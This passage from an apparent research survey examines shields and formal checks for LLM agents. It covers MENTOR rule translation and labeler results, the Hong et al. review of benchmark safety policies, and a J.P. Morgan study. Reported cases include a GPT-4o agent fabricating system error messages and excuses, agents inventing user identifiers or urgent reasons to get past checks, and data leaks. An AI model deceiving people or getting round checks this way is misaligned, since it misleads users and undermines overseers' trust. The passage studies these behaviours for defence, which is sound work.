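They prove that the probability of issuing a controller that violates the intended rule is then at most α, provided that new requirements come from the same source as the known ones. This probability is measured over all requests, including those for which the system issues no controller. If the system issued controllers for only 10% of requests, a 5% limit would allow half of those controllers to be wrong. Their experiments are on vehicle navigation. To use the method for tool calls, a company would first need a set of its own rules with formulas it knew to be correct.

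### Changing the model that writes MENTOR's rules

Few studies of agents measure how translation quality affects the finished system. *MENTOR* measures this by repeating its translation loop with different models and running the same agents under each set of rules. The table shows Pass^3 with the prompt shield, where Pass^3 is the percentage of tasks on which all three runs succeeded. Each cell lists office operations first, then retail.

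| Agent | Rules by Claude Opus 5 | Rules by Claude Sonnet | Rules by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 / 28 | 9 / 25 | 47 / 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64 / 39 | 34 / 46 | 68 / 39 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 75 / 33 | 68 / 32 | 79 / 35 |

GPT-5.5's rules gave the best results in operations, but in retail Llama succeeded on only 9% of tasks with them, compared with 28% with Claude Opus 5's rules. Claude Sonnet's rules did badly in operations and about as well as the others in retail. A model that writes good rules for one manual may therefore write poor ones for another. The weaker agents were more sensitive to which model wrote the rules, perhaps because they followed the shield's advice less reliably when it was confusing.

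These scores come from the benchmark's own evaluator, so a wrong rule can lower them. The scores do not show which rules were wrong, or whether those rules allowed forbidden calls or blocked permitted ones.

### How one wrong label approves a forbidden call

A perfect formula can still fail if a fact is wrong. MENTOR's travel manual forbids flights under 500 km, and its distance tool replies in free text, which the labeler turns into one of a few fixed labels. Suppose the manual counts distance by air, and the agent checks a route on which flying is forbidden:

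1. The tool replies that the cities are 460 km apart by air and 530 km by road.
2. The labeler picks the wrong number and outputs "500 km or more".
3. The game moves to its "500 km or more" state, as it should for that label.
4. The agent proposes a flight. In that state the template marks flights as progressing, so MENTOR allows the call.

The rule, the automaton and the solution of the game are all correct. The progress marks make the error worse, because MENTOR may now suggest the forbidden flight, and the token shield makes the model more likely to write it. Gu and Zhu's proof for their Petri-net harness would not help here, because it assumes that each recorded step matches the real one.

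Sometimes the agent supplies the false fact. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which guards blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. One reason was that the models made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. Dantas and colleagues warn that this result rests on a single study, but it suggests that labelers should take facts from sources the agent cannot write to.

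In the travel task, MENTOR's labeler reads the traveller's request before the first call and records whether it gives an urgent reason. When the booking tool refused business class because the trip was not urgent, unshielded agents often tried again with an invented urgent reason. Under MENTOR, a reason the agent invents later does not change the record.

### MENTOR with weaker labelers

A second MENTOR experiment keeps the rules and changes the labeler. The table again shows Pass^3 with the prompt shield, in percent.

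| Labeler | Sneaky Sasquatch: Qwen3 | Sneaky Sasquatch: Gemma 4 | Retail: Qwen3 | Retail: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 79 | 35 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 62 | 39 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 68 | 60 | 44 | 28 |
| Five open-weight models, not fine-tuned | 2–7 | 5–9 | 35–44 | 25–28 |

In Sneaky Sasquatch, the shield with an untuned labeler did much worse than no shield, likely because missing or wrong labels left required calls blocked. Without a shield, Qwen3 succeeded in all five runs on at least 33% of tasks and Gemma 4 on at least 23%, and their rates for succeeding in all three of three runs cannot be lower than that. In retail, the choice of labeler made little difference.

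Fine-tuning a model with only four billion parameters solved most of the problem. The model learned from GPT-4.1's labels on other benchmarks and on synthetic examples. Its training data also gives a rough measure of GPT-4.1's consistency. MENTOR's developers reworded 160 texts three times each and kept the 441 of 480 versions that GPT-4.1 labelled the same as the original. The label changed for the other 39, or about 8%, although some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning.

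### Requirements that no tool check covers

Someone has to state a rule before anyone can translate it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements and another 24% gave only undefined goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", so 85% had no concrete policy for verifying an agent's behaviour.

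Hong and colleagues then examined three policies in detail and judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each requirement. Two were the human-written policies for τ²-bench and CAR-bench, which tests in-car voice assistants. The third was for MedAgentBench, a hospital-records benchmark that had no safety policy, so they generated one with language models and an automated hazard analysis.

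| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Need temporal logic or information-flow tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 | 0 |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 5 |
| All | 126 | 93 (74%) | 5 |

At most five of the 93 enforceable requirements therefore need temporal logic, all of them from the generated policy. The number could be lower because the study combines temporal logic with information-flow tracking, which follows where sensitive data goes. Most of the other requirements need only a check of a call's arguments against the database, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

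This count understates how many requirements concern order. "Get the customer's confirmation before cancelling" is a temporal rule, but the study lists user confirmation as a separate, simpler mechanism. A database can also store the relevant history, so a tool only has to read a flight's current status to stop an agent cancelling it after departure. Hong and colleagues class some rules about order, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details, as unenforceable because they govern the conversation.

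They also ran agents with and without checks for the enforceable requirements. With the policy only in its prompt, GPT-5 broke at least one of these requirements in 20% of τ²-bench's airline tasks and 21% of CAR-bench tasks. The checks reduce both figures to zero by design. Task completion rose from 68% to 70% on τ²-bench, which could be chance, and from 59% to 72% on CAR-bench.

The figure of zero violations for τ²-bench covers 42 of its 51 requirements. The agent can still break the other nine, which concern things like tone, common sense and invented information. One forbids the agent from telling a customer anything that did not come from the customer or a tool.

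### An agent with no permitted answer

An agent may be more likely to invent information when its rules leave it nothing else to say. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a J.P. Morgan study, begins with an incident in a deployment test. A banking agent based on GPT-4o had refused several requests for billing data from a user who had not verified their identity. When the user threatened that the connection would "die", the agent replied with what looked like a Python error message. It did this three times, then carried on normally when the user offered to verify. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, no such error had occurred. The messages support this, because each contains a memory address with the letter "w", which is not a hexadecimal digit.

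To study this behaviour, they put GPT-4o under a finite-state machine with the step from the start to the billing page removed, so that no sequence of permitted actions could satisfy the customer. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Its prompt never mentioned system errors or timeouts. The agent's prompt became more restrictive from level to level:

| Level | What the level adds | Turns | Turns with fabrication |
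|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | threats of replacement, permission for plausible explanations, hints | 360 | 0 |
| 4 | a dashboard that warns of data leaks | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | no billing data in the context, detection of leaving the assigned role | 300 | 22 |
| 6 | no knowledge of the bank's policies | 30 | 4 |
| 7 | a ban on retracting earlier claims, sample excuses | 300 | 100 |

At level 5, the agent told a customer that a hand-off between the customer-record system and the billing module was running late. Its prompt mentioned a screen that was still loading, but no billing module or hand-off.

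The totals for levels 5 and 7 include eight long sessions of 60 turns, four at each level. Fabrication appeared in six of them, starting between turns 11 and 32 and affecting one to 30 turns per session. Rodríguez and colleagues report 3.8 times as many fabricated turns per session at level 7 as at level 5, but they include a session without fabrication in one level's average and leave one out of the other's. Treating these sessions the same way in both averages gives a ratio of about five.

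In another test, the agent received the correct billing data partway through. It used the data if it had not yet fabricated anything, used it only partly after one fabricated turn, and ignored it after two or more. Each of the six conditions had a single trial, so this is only weak evidence that early fabrications make later ones more likely.

The study is also limited to one older model from one company. The levels appear to be cumulative, so by level 5 the agent already had permission to offer "plausible explanations" and hints about how to do so. These alone produced no fabrication at levels 2 and 3, but they may have shaped what the agent did once other answers were ruled out. Level 7 also supplies examples. The count for level 4 is questionable because the text describes the agent inventing "audit restrictions" at that level, while the table counts no fabrication. The experiments show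 that GPT-4o can fabricate under such conditions, but not how often deployed agents do so.

The experimenters repeated the test in five divisions of the bank, and at level 5 the agent fabricated in all of them except compliance. In compliance, the agent's formal role allowed it to say truthfully that it was not authorised to comment. This suggests that giving agents in other roles a truthful way to decline might prevent fabrication.

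### What a realizability check could have flagged

Rodríguez and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent's constraints are compatible before it answers. For the part of their set-up that concerns actions, this is easy. Let `show` mean that the agent shows the bill and `transfer` that it passes the customer to someone else. The rules amount to

`G ¬show`

`G ¬transfer`

`F(show ∨ transfer)`

No trace satisfies all three, so even ContrAgent's test for contradictory rules would find the conflict.

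A more realistic case needs a solver. Suppose the agent may show the bill once the customer has verified their identity, but only if the billing service responds. Without the first rule, some traces satisfy the other two, so a satisfiability test passes. A realizability check fails because the service could stay down for the whole session.

The designer could then add a third way to finish, `decline`, in which the scaffold sends a fixed message that the bank cannot show the bill at present:

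`F(show ∨ transfer ∨ decline)`

This obligation is realizable if the scaffold can send the message itself. This option would be especially useful for shields that, like MENTOR, prevent an agent from finishing while an obligation is open. Nobody has yet tested whether these shields cause fabrication.

The check covers only what the designer formalizes. The prompt included the instructions "stay in your role" and "be helpful", but a solver can use them only if someone defines them as facts about messages and a labeler detects those facts.

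The check also cannot detect a lie, because the trace records tool calls and results but not the agent's messages. Suppose the agent says in one run that it has no access to the bill, and in another that the billing module timed out after 30 seconds. If the tool calls and results are the same in both runs, the traces are identical and the automaton gives the same verdict. Rodríguez and colleagues propose having a second language model compare the agent's claims with the system's logs. This would add messages to the trace as labelled facts, though the labels could be wrong, as with any labeler.

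An agent may also fail to take an honest exit when it has one. In the 360 turns without fabrication, GPT-4o leaked data from its context 62 times. The finite-state machine could not prevent this, because the agent could repeat what it had already read without taking a forbidden action. An engineer can prevent such leaks by keeping account data out of the context until the customer has verified their identity. In this study, however, the first counted fabrications appeared at the level that removed the data, so an agent without the data needs a permitted way to say that it doesn't have it.
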